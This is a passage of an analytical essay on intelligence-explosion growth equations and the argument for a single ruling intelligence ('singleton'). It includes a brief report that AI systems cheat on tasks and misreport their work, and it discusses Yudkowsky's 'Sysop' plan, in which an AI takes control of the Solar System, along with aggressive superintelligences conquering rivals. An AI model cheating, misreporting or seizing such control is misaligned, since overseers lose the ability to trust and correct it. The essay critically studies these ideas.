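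Governments have done less. At the end of September, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported, and signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors. The United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to keep talking, with the next exchange due by November.

The year's evidence therefore supports Vinge about companies acting alone, which can stop briefly after a scare but find it expensive to stop for long. It doesn't test his claim that a ban would fail even if every government were frightened, because governments have never tried one together.

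## The growth curves used to predict a runaway

In 1998, Hanson found only an analogy supporting Vinge's timing, but other futurists had already tried to predict a runaway with equations, and more did so later. In all these equations, how fast ability grows depends on how much ability there already is. The disputes are about how strong that dependence is, because a small difference can change the prediction from slowing growth to growth that becomes infinite on a particular date.

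People were extending growth curves to infinity before computers existed. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal extraction was doubling, though extraction didn't keep doubling at that rate. Fisher and Severini recount that he later applied the law to human thought and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

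### Solving the growth equation

Dividing both sides of dA/dt = kA^p by A^p and integrating gives the ability A at time t, where p is the growth exponent. If A starts at 1 and k is 1, the solution is A = (1 + (1 − p)t)^(1/(1 − p)), or e^t when p is 1. The table gives three cases.

| Time t | p = 0.5: A = (1 + t/2)² | p = 1: A = e^t | p = 1.5: A = 1/(1 − t/2)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
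| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 1.9 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |
| 1.99 | 3.98 | 7.32 | 40,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |
| 10 | 36 | 22,026 | no value |

The doubling times explain the difference. When p is 1, every doubling takes 0.69 units of time. When p is 0.5, each doubling takes about 41 percent longer than the one before. When p is 1.5, the first doubling takes 0.59 units and each later one takes 71 percent as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into two units of time.

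The roboticist Hans Moravec was surprised by how little it takes to produce an infinity. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), he wrote the exponent as (n + 1)/n and showed that ability becomes infinite at t = n. An exponent of 2 gives an infinity at t = 1, an exponent of 1.1 at t = 10, and an exponent of 1.01 at t = 100. The date moves later as the exponent approaches 1, but any exponent above 1 still gives an infinity at a finite time.

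Forecasting is therefore very difficult when p is close to 1. By t = 5, ability has grown 132-fold if p is 0.99 and 169-fold if p is 1.01. Someone with rough measurements could easily confuse the two curves, but only the second becomes infinite, at t = 100.

### Solomonoff's "infinity point"

Ray Solomonoff, who worked on making machines learn from examples, built such a model eleven years before Yudkowsky's first essay on the subject. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) expected a machine with human problem-solving ability in several fields, then machines that together matched all computer scientists, and finally machines far beyond them. His equations covered what happened after a starting date that was very uncertain, because he thought the general theory of problem solving that had to come first might take from 1 to 50 years.

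He let c stand for the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and x for the computing power a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the constant yearly spending on AI computers, and a is another constant.

- dc/dt = Rx
- d(ln x)/dt = ac

In the first equation, the community grows as fast as the money can buy computing power. In the second, the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff set the constant of proportionality, *a*, at 0.1733, so that the original community would halve the cost of computing every four years. A community twice as large would halve it in two years.

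Together, these equations give dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R. The squared term soon dominates, so the community grows as it would with an exponent of 2 and eventually becomes infinite. This happens after about 11 years if each year's spending would buy a tenth of the human community's capacity at the starting price. Spending ten times as much shortens the time to between four and five years, and spending a tenth as much lengthens it to about 21.

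Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to one brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. At that price, ten thousand such machines would have cost 100 billion dollars, but forty years later they would cost only 100 million. He thought a forecast of infinite growth over the following 11 years was "a bit high", but that hundredfold growth was very likely. People would then face a century's worth of inventions in a single year.

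He also warned that an infinity in science usually means the equations are no longer valid. Computing had become cheaper only because engineers kept finding radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. For undiscovered technologies, he wrote, there was only "a faith based on performance of the past". His equations also assume that doubling the number of researchers always doubles the rate of improvement, even as the easier discoveries run out.

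### Moravec's weaker assumptions

Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, related computer speed V to the world's knowledge W. He assumed that each addition to knowledge multiplies speed, which gives V = e^W. For example, if a new algorithm halves the work and a new circuit design doubles the number of components on a chip, the two together make the computer four times as fast.

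In Moravec's model, if a fixed number of people add to knowledge at a steady rate, computer speed V grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers do all the research, knowledge grows in proportion to V, and the solution is V = −1/t, where t is the time in years relative to a critical date and is negative before it. In Moravec's units, V is 0.1 ten years before that date, 1 a year before, and infinite on the date itself.

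Moravec thought V = e^W was "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete and searching a larger store of knowledge takes more computing. He tried weaker assumptions. If speed is proportional to knowledge, knowledge grows exponentially, but if speed grows as the square of knowledge, knowledge again becomes infinite in a finite time. Speed could grow this way if more knowledge made each computer faster and increased the number of computers by the same factor.

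This shows that a growth curve can reach infinity without a very generous assumption, but not that the assumption is true. On the Extropians list, Finney objected that knowledge was unlikely to keep growing in proportion to computing power, because returns would diminish and a growing number of computers and people would be harder to coordinate. Another member thought the more serious problem was that such exercises tried to reinvent fifty years of economic research on growth. The criticism was fair, and the better models of the 2020s start from that research.

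### Yudkowsky's series

Yudkowsky's 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity* contains the simplest version of the argument. It assumes that computing speed doubles every two years. If the researchers are themselves programs running on these computers, he reasoned, speed should double every two years of *their* time. Once their speed has doubled, they do two years' work in one year, and speed doubles again. The next doubling takes six months, the one after that three months, and so on.

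The doublings take 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 4 years in total. After n doublings, 4/2^n years remain before the researchers' speed becomes infinite. After ten doublings, the researchers are 1,024 times as fast and about a day and a half remains. The twenty-first doubling takes about one minute. In that minute, the researchers would have to design a new generation of chips, build or refit the factories, make the chips and move themselves onto them.

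Suppose instead that no doubling can take less than three months. The first four doublings take 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 years, so the researchers are 16 times as fast after three years and nine months. From then on, speed doubles every three months, which is ordinary exponential growth of 16-fold a year. At the four-year mark, when speed becomes infinite in the original series, the researchers are 32 times as fast as they were at the start, and a year later they are 512 times as fast. Speed no longer becomes infinite, but few institutions could keep up with a 16-fold improvement every year. The growth rate depends heavily on the minimum doubling time, and with a minimum of one year, speed would only double each year.

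Hanson raised a different objection in November 1996. He said becoming smarter might get harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer to make each improvement. Yudkowsky answered that a "recursive Moore's Law" would outpace any growth in a task's difficulty. Hanson replied that computer power isn't the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky still needed an argument for a doubling every two subjective years. Eugene Leitl, another member, denied even the two-year doubling, because memory wasn't keeping pace with processors.

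Yudkowsky's answer assumes what Hanson was questioning, because improving computers may itself get harder. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last, it takes 75 percent as long, and the curve reaches infinity after eight years instead of four. If the research required doubles each time, every doubling takes two years and progress doesn't accelerate. If it triples, progress slows down.

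The eighteen-fold fall in research productivity that Thorstad cites comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, and describes research on computer chips from 1971 to 2014. With a doubling every two years, that period contains about 21 doublings, so each required roughly 14 percent more research than the one before. With this increase added, Yudkowsky's series reaches infinity after about 4.7 years instead of 4. On these figures, the decline is too slow to prevent a runaway if the researchers' speed also doubles with each doubling.

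That result requires faster thinking to substitute for everything else that chip research uses, but factories and test equipment don't speed up with the researchers' minds. The decline in productivity is therefore a weaker objection to Yudkowsky's series than it first appears, and the physical minimum time for each doubling is a stronger one.

In *Whose fault are the infinities?*, Yudkowsky (1999) asked the Extropians list whether he was the first to suggest that the process might actually go to infinity. Solomonoff had published the same conclusion eleven years before Yudkowsky's essay.

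### Kurzweil's law and the S-curve objection

Ray Kurzweil's version, which he calls the law of accelerating returns, became much better known, although its equations give less extreme growth. In the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, he begins by assuming that computing speed is proportional to knowledge, and that the rate at which knowledge grows is proportional to computing speed. This makes p equal to 1, so both grow exponentially.

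Kurzweil's (2001) data seemed to show computing power growing faster than exponentially. By his account, it doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle, and every year by the end. He called this "double" exponential growth, in which the rate of growth itself grows exponentially. He concluded that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000.

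The choice of computing power does much of the work here. Hanson, in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), observed that over the previous few centuries population had doubled about every 70 years, consumption per person about every 35, and scientific progress about every 15. Computing had doubled every two years, but only for half a century. It was an exception, so its curve is poor evidence about technology in general. Bostrom also expected Moore's law to have little predictive power beyond about fifteen years, as he wrote in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*

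A hardware trend doesn't show when machines will reach human-level intelligence either. In 1988 Moravec predicted that a ten-million-dollar supercomputer would have enough power for human-level AI before 2010. In November 1999 Finney noticed that Moravec now expected machines to reach human intelligence by 2040.

The best-known objection to Kurzweil's law comes from the physicist Theodore Modis, who argues that growth in nature follows an S-curve, rising slowly, then quickly, and then leveling off as it approaches a limit. On this view, Kurzweil mistook the early part of an S-curve for an exponential. Modis also objects to the idea of a "knee" where an exponential turns sharply upward. An exponential grows at the same percentage rate throughout, so it has no such point, and the apparent knee moves when the graph's scale changes.

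A forecaster could easily mistake the early part of an S-curve for exponential growth. On the standard S-curve, the percentage growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the limit has been reached. At 1 percent of the limit, the rate is still 99 percent of its original value, and at 10 percent of the limit it is 90 percent. If the data stop there, the forecaster would have to detect a one-tenth drop in the growth rate, and measurements of technology are rarely precise enough to show it.

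Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but argues that a new one takes over when the old one levels off, as transistors did from vacuum tubes, and that this "cascade of S-curves" adds up to an exponential. The history of computing supports him up to a point. But past replacements don't guarantee the next one, and Solomonoff had admitted that he was relying on faith that it would come. Kurzweil treats the pattern as a law that has held since the Big Bang, which a few decades of data on computers can't establish.

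Modis tested the wider claim by counting historical milestones. He wrote in 2021 that the exponential trend implied about five milestones as important as the internet or nuclear energy in the previous twenty years, and that none had occurred. His count depends on who picks the milestones, and many people would now add large language models. His objection to extrapolation is more convincing, but the height of an S-curve's limit is unknown, so growth that must eventually level off could do so below human intelligence or far above it.

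### Why infinite growth needs ever shorter rounds

The philosopher Toby Ord found a more basic problem with the equations whose solutions become infinite. An equation such as dA/dt = kA^p treats improvement as continuous, so each tiny gain immediately starts producing further gains. Real AI systems improve in rounds, because researchers have to finish a new system before it can help them build the next. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Ord therefore treats the length of each round, the generation time, as a separate quantity.

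Suppose ability starts at 1 and increases once a year by the square of its current value. Over the first five years it rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442, and it remains finite after any number of years. If ability instead grows continuously, at a yearly rate equal to its square, it becomes infinite after one year.

Ord proves that ability becomes infinite at a finite date only if the durations of all the rounds add up to a finite total and the gains add up without limit.

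For example, suppose the rounds take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Their total duration has no limit, and the first ten thousand rounds take nearly ten years. Ability can't become infinite at a finite date on this schedule, even if it grows enormously in every round. If the rounds instead take 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, all of them together take two years. Ability then becomes infinite after two years, even if each round adds only one unit.

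Yudkowsky's series reaches infinity in a finite time because each round takes half as long as the one before, and a minimum round length would prevent this. Ord thinks a minimum is very likely. Redesigning the software around a model might take seconds, but improving a model's initial training takes months, and developing a successor to the most advanced chip-making machines takes decades. The faster kinds of improvement cover only a small part of what makes an AI better at research, so he expects them to run out unless the slower kinds continue too.

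In the continuous equations, growth can also be faster than exponential without ability becoming infinite at a finite date. The time needed to get from one level of ability to another is the sum of the times needed for each small gain, and ability becomes infinite at a finite date only if this sum stays finite as ability increases without limit. If ability A follows dA/dt = A log A, the sum becomes infinite, so ability is finite at every date. Starting from 2, it is about 6.6 at t = 1, 168 at t = 2, 1.1 million at t = 3, and 27 quadrillion at t = 4.

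Moravec found this intermediate kind of growth in 2003, and Ord reports that Kurzweil preferred it to the infinite kind. Kurzweil found it hard to explain how infinite knowledge could come from a finite world. Although he is the writer most closely associated with the singularity, he therefore didn't expect one in the mathematical sense. In the continuous equations, intermediate growth occurs only within a narrow range of assumptions. If improvement comes in rounds, it occurs whenever the gains grow faster than ability does but the rounds can't become arbitrarily short.

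People watching for warning signs might conclude that an AI's ability was heading for infinity if it grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. Ord points out that this pattern, if it continued, would give growth of e^(0.05t²), which doesn't reach infinity in a finite time. Measurements over a limited period can't confirm or rule out an infinity, because that depends on the curve's whole range.

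Ord expects progress to go through several phases if AI takes over its own development. It begins at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain. As AI does more of the work, each round of improvement takes less time and growth speeds up. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, provided that each round still multiplies ability by the same factor. Growth eventually levels off, perhaps because of limits on hardware, training data or the kind of algorithm in use, and possibly well below the highest intelligence that physics allows.

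He doesn't find any of this reassuring. If AI made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else about the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old rate. A tenfold speed-up could be possible even if ability can't become infinite, and society would find it hard to cope with either.

### Whether ideas run out faster than researchers multiply

Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis also applies to these finite speed-ups. He argues that the hypothesis is an extraordinary claim that needs correspondingly strong evidence. He doubts its supporters have that evidence, because ideas get harder to find, a single slow part of the process can hold back the rest, and engineers will run into physical limits on hardware. He also argues that exponentially more computing power has produced only roughly linear gains at tasks such as chess and weather prediction.

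This last argument depends on the scale used to measure improvement. Ord points out that the Elo ratings used for chess programs are logarithmic, so every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten. A program that gains 400 points each decade is improving linearly in rating and exponentially in its odds of winning, and neither description is more correct. Ord's reply answers only part of Thorstad's argument, because weather forecasts have less arbitrary scales, such as how many days ahead a forecast is useful.

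People can try to measure whether ideas get harder to find too quickly for a runaway. Twenty-two researchers, including academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, reviewed the evidence in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026). They start from a standard equation in the economics of innovation, in which dA/dt is proportional to A^(1 − β) × E^λ. Here A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour. λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

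If AI does all the research, research labour (E) grows in proportion to the level of software (A), because better software lets the same computers run more automated researchers. The equation becomes dA/dt = cA^(1 + λ − β), where c is a constant, so the growth exponent p is 1 + λ − β.

Chan and colleagues discuss a different number, the "returns to research effort", r = λ/β, which is roughly how many times software quality doubles when research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, which happens exactly when p is above 1, but the two numbers usually differ. If λ is 1 and β is 0.2, for example, r is 5 and p is 1.8. The chip data above imply a value of r close to 5. However, Chan and colleagues note that the chip figures include spending on equipment as well as labour, which makes r higher than it would be for labour alone.

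The estimates used for AI come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied three subfields and found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9. The averages are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so p is about 1.39. The value of r is also about 1.39, but only because β is so close to 1.

With these values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76 percent as long as the last. Chan and colleagues assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly how long software improvements currently take to double the efficiency of AI training. Nine doublings then take about 17 months, by which time progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

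If the same series continued forever, it would reach infinity before the nineteenth month, less than two months later. The ninth doubling takes about 15 days, but Chan and colleagues report that a large training run can take three months or more. Developers might get around this by improving an existing model without retraining it from scratch, or by fitting several doublings into one run, but nobody knows how far either method can go. The later part of the calculation is therefore much less believable than the earlier part.

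The estimates of r are also very uncertain. The 90 percent ranges for the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of them extend well below 1, where progress would fade instead of accelerating. The data come from a period when computing power was growing quickly, so some gains attributed to researchers may have come from larger computers, which would make r too high. The estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which could make r too low. Ho and Whitfill estimated labour by counting the people who published papers, a rough measure that could bias r in either direction.

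The average λ of 1.40 is also odd, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would be just under 1 and the acceleration would disappear. The prediction therefore depends heavily on λ, which nobody has measured well. This check is rough, because λ and β are estimated together and a lower λ would probably come with a lower β.

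On balance, these estimates count against the claim that diminishing returns clearly prevent a runaway. But they don't meet Thorstad's demand for strong evidence that growth would keep accelerating across many orders of magnitude, and Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1.

### What else could slow the loop

The calculation leaves out computing power, which researchers need for experiments as well as for running AI systems. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could generate about ten trillion tokens (the pieces of text that a model produces) per day. If a researcher's daily work takes about 500,000 tokens, that would equal the work of around 20 million researchers. Their range is 2 million to 200 million, assuming that expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's.

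A leading company now employs thousands of researchers. If it had millions of AI researchers and the same computers, each would have roughly a thousandth as much computing power for experiments, before subtracting the computing power needed to run the AIs. Whether this would stop the loop depends on how large the experiments have to be. The limited data suggest that if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, software improvements alone can't cause an intelligence explosion. If researchers can learn what works from small experiments, limited computing power is a much weaker obstacle. In some cases researchers already extrapolate successfully from small models, but some methods prove useful only at large scale.

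Training data could run short too. The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, models can learn from their own attempts because a computer can check the answers. AI research shares some of this advantage, since a program can often test quickly whether a change made training more efficient. Biology has much less of it because many results require laboratory experiments.

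Tasks that AI can't do would also limit the gain. If machines did 90 percent of the work instantly and people did the remaining 10 percent at the old speed, the whole process would be at most ten times as fast. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which automating both software and hardware research fast enough would, in principle, overcome such bottlenecks. But they have no data on which tasks will be hardest to automate, or how much those tasks would slow the rest.

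### AI's contribution to AI research so far

Anthropic has published some of the most specific figures. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings behind the second figure, so an outside check would be valuable.

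Neither figure measures how much faster research has become. If 26 percent of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the speed would require half of the work to take no time. The real effect could be larger, because AI also helps with work that people lead and can try experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time for. It could be smaller if people must spend hours checking the results. Writing code is an even less direct measure, since a project may be held up by a lack of computers or good ideas.

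In 2023, AI systems could complete only research tasks that take human experts seconds, but they can now complete tasks that take experts hours or days. They still cheat on some tasks and misreport some of their work. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that take experienced researchers hours or days to complete.

The best-known trend comes from the evaluation organisation METR, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they take a skilled person. This length first doubled about every 7 months and has doubled about every 3 months since 2024. Chan and colleagues note that if the faster trend continued, AI could complete research projects that take people several months by mid-2028.

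Ord doubts that METR's time horizon can reveal an intelligence explosion. A system that never made a mistake on METR's kind of task would have an infinite time horizon, but it might still be bad at learning from few examples or having original ideas. The curve could therefore reach infinity without anything dramatic happening. Also, METR's longest current tasks take people 16 hours, so its estimates beyond that length aren't reliable.

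Sceptics have had similar trouble with measurement. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argued that no system had ever sustained its own improvement and that returns were diminishing. His evidence was that annual AI spending rose from 52 billion dollars to a projected 250 billion, while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But no model can score above 100 percent, so gains must shrink as models approach a perfect score, whether or not research is getting harder.

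El Louadi also argued, more convincingly, that if AI were driving its own progress, each improvement should need less human effort and computing power over time. Companies were instead spending more and more. His statement that people controlled every stage of the work is less convincing now that AI systems carry out so much research under loose supervision. People still set the direction of that research, though, and nothing reported in 2026 shows a system repeatedly improving itself without them.

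*The economics of recursive self-improvement* (July 2026), by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, comes closest to a direct test. It examines whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. According to Chan and colleagues, the paper found that the productivity gains from automating AI research are still too small for this, though newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

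Companies hold most of the information that would improve these estimates. To measure the returns to research effort, outsiders would need to know how each company divides its spending between human researchers, computing for experiments, and computing for AI systems that do research. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standardised reports on the automation of AI research. Ord suggests requiring companies to report their generation times, especially for initial training and for later training on problems with checkable answers. If those times stopped falling while AI did more of the work, they would probably be near their minimum.

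## The case for a single ruling intelligence

Even if machine ability grew at a runaway pace, that wouldn't determine who governed afterwards. Bostrom's case for a single ruler, step 5 of the larger claim, relies little on growth curves. He argues that independent powers may be unable to solve certain problems, that one agency above them could, and that such an agency will probably form. He wrote up the argument in 2005, drawing on informal remarks he had published in 2002. By then Yudkowsky and other members of the Extropians list and SL4 had spent years arguing about a version in which the agency was a machine.

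### What counts as one agency

Bostrom requires a singleton to be secure against every threat and to control its domain, but he leaves its structure open. Even a world with no government might qualify, because if every advanced culture came to accept the same basic values, he would count those values and everyone who held them as a single agency.

A moral code could also spread until it had the same effect. Suppose it tells its followers to favour one another. A merchant who ignores the code loses one customer in ten when 10 percent of traders follow it, but nine in ten when 90 percent do, and so has a strong reason to join as it spreads. This works only if followers can tell who is breaking the code and punish them.

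A singleton could contain many groups pursuing different goals, as a liberal democracy does. If it were a machine, people living under it might hardly notice it, because it could enforce only a few background conditions, such as security, and leave everything else alone. But a government of the whole Earth wouldn't be a singleton if independent space colonies or aliens were within reach.

This breadth makes the hypothesis more likely to be true but less informative. Someone can expect the world to share a moral code one day without expecting a machine to rule it.

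### Four problems for one agency

In a coordination problem, everyone would prefer that all sides held back, but each side does better by going ahead whatever the others do. Bostrom groups such different arrangements under one word because all of them could solve problems of this kind. He lists four that may matter for humanity's future:

- Arms races are expensive even without a war, and future weapons could make them fatal.
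- A race to colonise space could burn up resources that everyone might have shared.
- A state, an elite or one person with a decisive technological lead could harm everyone else or seize enormous wealth.
- Evolution could favour traits that nobody values. For example, if minds without leisure or friendships copied themselves faster, they would eventually outnumber the rest. A singleton could change which traits help a mind to reproduce.

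Hanson agreed with the premise behind the last of these. On the Extropians list, Hanson (2003) wrote that only unified control over the universe could take over evolution in the long run. He was replying to Robert Bradbury, who had suggested that advanced life would naturally come to prefer staying put and out of sight.

The inequality problem is a strange reason to want a singleton, since the state or person with the lead might well become one. Bostrom argues that people could share the benefits more fairly if they set up a singleton before anyone gains that lead. That is a reason to act early only if someone is otherwise likely to gain it.

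### Hanson's race to colonise space

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) worked through one of these problems in detail, asking how colonists would behave if nobody could enforce property rights in unclaimed star systems. In his model, "seeds" travel between "oases", places with resources such as stars. Where a seed lands, a colony grows and launches more seeds. Hanson assumes that whoever lands first keeps the oasis, that colonists have different values and are free to act on them, and that the process continues for a very long time.

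At the frontier, where nearly every oasis is still empty, the number of new colonies that each colony founds is roughly

G = R / (C × A)

where R is what the colony has to spend after paying for its launching equipment, C is the cost of one seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the journey. If G is above 1, colonists can leave a little sooner or fly a little farther and still replace themselves. Some of them will, and their descendants will pull ahead of the rest. This stops only when G has fallen to 1 at the very front. Colonists there move at the highest average speed they can sustain, and only one seed from each colony survives to found another.

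These conditions also favour tough seeds. If the danger is the same in every light year, making a seed twice as tough can raise its chance of survival from one in a trillion to one in a million. Doubling its toughness again raises the chance to one in a thousand.

A group that shows restraint can lose to a hurried one without any fighting. Suppose two groups leave the same star in ships that travel at half the speed of light, and oases are 10 light years apart. One group spends 20 years at each oasis, and the other spends 100 years at each, building a lasting society. The hurried group advances 10 light years every 40 years, and the patient group does so every 120. When the hurried group is 1,000 light years out, the patient group has reached 333. The patient group's sphere then has less than 4 percent of the volume of the hurried group's.

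Hanson compared the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. In the same way, resources that can't support rapid growth would survive. Bostrom cites the model as predicting what would happen without a singleton, but Hanson's own claim was weaker. He said his assumptions weren't the only reasonable ones, and he left property rights and other forms of coordination among colonies for later research. He mainly wanted to explain why astronomers see no aliens.

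When Hanson presented the paper to the Extropians list in March 1998, Wei Dai objected that the pressure for speed might apply only at the borders between competing regions, leaving their interiors almost untouched. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long but said someone would have to model it. *Space races*, a later paper from the Future of Humanity Institute, points out that Hanson's colonists make short hops, so selection acts over many generations. If ships can fly very long distances, there are fewer generations and the pressure may be much weaker. Colonists who wanted good lives could also hurry at the frontier and build their societies afterwards, as long as they kept their values along the way.

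A singleton could prevent the race only if it existed before the fastest ships left, because nothing it sent later could catch them. Since its orders would take years to reach distant colonies, it would also have to put its rules on board every ship, either as values shared by all the colonists or as copies of the same machine. An ordinary world government would therefore not be enough. Hanson (2008) later wrote that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

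### Whether the world is heading that way

Even if a singleton would be useful, one may not form. To argue that one will, Bostrom relies first on the long trend from bands to states and international bodies, citing Robert Wright's book *Nonzero*. But political integration has often reversed. The Roman, Mongol and European colonial empires broke up, as did the Soviet Union. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today, largely because larger political units split.

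The new states joined a growing number of international bodies, which a defender of the trend could count as a new level of organisation, even though the units got smaller. But this level lacks both of the powers Bostrom's definition requires. The United Nations can't tax anyone or move a border against a great power's wishes, and any of five countries can veto a Security Council resolution. The final merger into a world state would also differ from earlier ones. Cities and tribes often united against a common enemy, but a world state would have none unless someone lived beyond Earth.

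Bostrom thinks better surveillance, reliable lie detection and mind control could make a singleton easier to create, while cryptography could make a centralised one harder. Surveillance seems to deserve less weight than he gives it, because a reliable lie detector would also let rival governments check each other's promises, which would make a world government less necessary as well as easier to run. Another of his arguments, based on a decisive lead in AI or nanotechnology, depends on the disputed step 4.

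Bostrom also expects support for a singleton to grow if coordination problems become more obvious, especially after a catastrophe. The years after Hiroshima were a fair test of this prediction. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority over atomic energy, with inspections and no veto over punishments. The Soviet Union refused, and in 1949 it tested its own bomb. Setting up a singleton is itself a coordination problem, since it would require states to give up their independence when they don't trust one another enough even to limit their weapons. Bostrom accepts that people may resist a singleton if its drawbacks seem to outweigh its benefits, and that imposing one on well-armed opponents could be dangerous.

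Bostrom's remaining reason is that a singleton might last forever once it had formed. Suppose that each century without a singleton brings a 1 percent chance that one forms. If singletons never collapse, the chance that one exists is 63 percent after 100 centuries and 95 percent after 300. If a singleton instead has a 5 percent chance of collapsing each century, the world will spend only about a sixth of its time under one in the long run. Bostrom's hypothesis would probably still come true as he words it, because he says only that a singleton will form, but history wouldn't end with it.

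He bases the claim of permanence on surveillance and mind-control technologies that could stop any internal challenge. East Germany collapsed in 1989 despite watching its citizens closely, but its people could see richer neighbours, and it depended on guards and officials who could change their minds. A machine that ruled the whole world would have no neighbours and might need no guards. Permanent rule is therefore more plausible for a machine than for a human government, though nobody has evidence about how stable such a machine would be.

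### Coordination without a ruler

Governments have solved some global problems by treaty. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed outside, and eventually every member of the United Nations joined. It works rather like Bostrom's self-enforcing moral code, but it covers only one subject.

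The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows the weakness of this approach. Members can leave after giving notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Treaties work best when cheating is slow, easy to see and brings little gain, but Bostrom fears that with advanced weapons or AI, one successful violation could bring a permanent advantage.

Even then, the world may not need an agency with general supremacy. Countries could form a federation and give it a single power, such as inspecting large computers, while keeping control of their armies, taxes and borders. The federation might prevent a race to build superintelligence without being a singleton. Bostrom could reply that it would have to overpower any member that refused inspection, and that an agency able to overpower every member would already be close to a singleton. This reply seems right if the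 most powerful countries refuse, but much weaker if only small countries do.

### Yudkowsky's Sysop

Yudkowsky was more interested in a ruling machine than in a world parliament. *The Plan to Singularity*, which he wrote before the Singularity Institute opened in July 2000, set the goal of creating at least one transhuman (a mind beyond the human level) with enough power to prevent catastrophe. He called a machine in this role a Sysop, short for "system operator", the person who runs a computer system and decides what its users may do.

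In March 2000 a member of the Extropians mailing list suggested that mutually assured destruction, the threat that keeps nuclear powers from attacking each other, was a cleverer idea than a single ruling intelligence. Yudkowsky answered that it wouldn't work for nanotechnology and certainly wouldn't work for superintelligent minds. When the member asked about taking charge himself, Yudkowsky refused to trust him, partly because he couldn't read the member's source code.

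That September the list discussed a "MatterOS", an operating system that would control matter. Yudkowsky thought this was too much power for any group of people, even the whole planet acting together, so he ruled out democratic singletons as well as dictatorial ones. He argued that even benevolent people aren't clever enough, and that a system without superintelligence would soon fall to one that had it.

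*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) gave the fullest argument for a Sysop. Yudkowsky started from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people are uploads living in independent communities called polises. Each polis is a computer perhaps a few metres across. Yudkowsky complained that Egan never explained why the polises were all peaceful, and considered two possibilities.

If attack is stronger than defence, peace lasts only until somebody creates an aggressive superintelligence. He compared this to turning over playing cards until the ace of spades appears. If one AI in a thousand is an aggressor, creating 3,000 of them gives a 95 percent chance of at least one aggressor. It then conquers everyone who doesn't already have strong enough defences.

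If defence is stronger than attack, a cruel ruler could create trillions of conscious beings inside a polis and torture them, and nobody outside could intervene. Yudkowsky called this a "hell polis". He concluded that the first successful Friendly AI, one that reliably benefits people, would probably make itself the operating system of the whole Solar System, and later of all human space.

The argument considers two possibilities but leaves out a third, which is that a polis might be able to resist any one attacker but not a hundred. Other polises could then join together to defeat an aggressor or break into a hell polis. Alliances work roughly this way. Whether they would work among superintelligences depends on how quickly an attacker could win and whether the others would act in time, and nobody knows either.

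In Yudkowsky's description of the transition, the AI would develop nanotechnology by the fastest available route, become a Sysop, and spread tiny machines across the Earth. It would then offer each person a choice between staying on Earth and uploading with a six-billionth share of the Solar System. New citizens would need a minimum amount of computing power, so that nobody could copy themselves into poverty. People could do what they liked with their own matter, but anyone who tried to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house would get an "illegal operation" error. Yudkowsky admitted that this sounded like a child's fantasy and suspected that the real future would be stranger.

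### The objections on the lists

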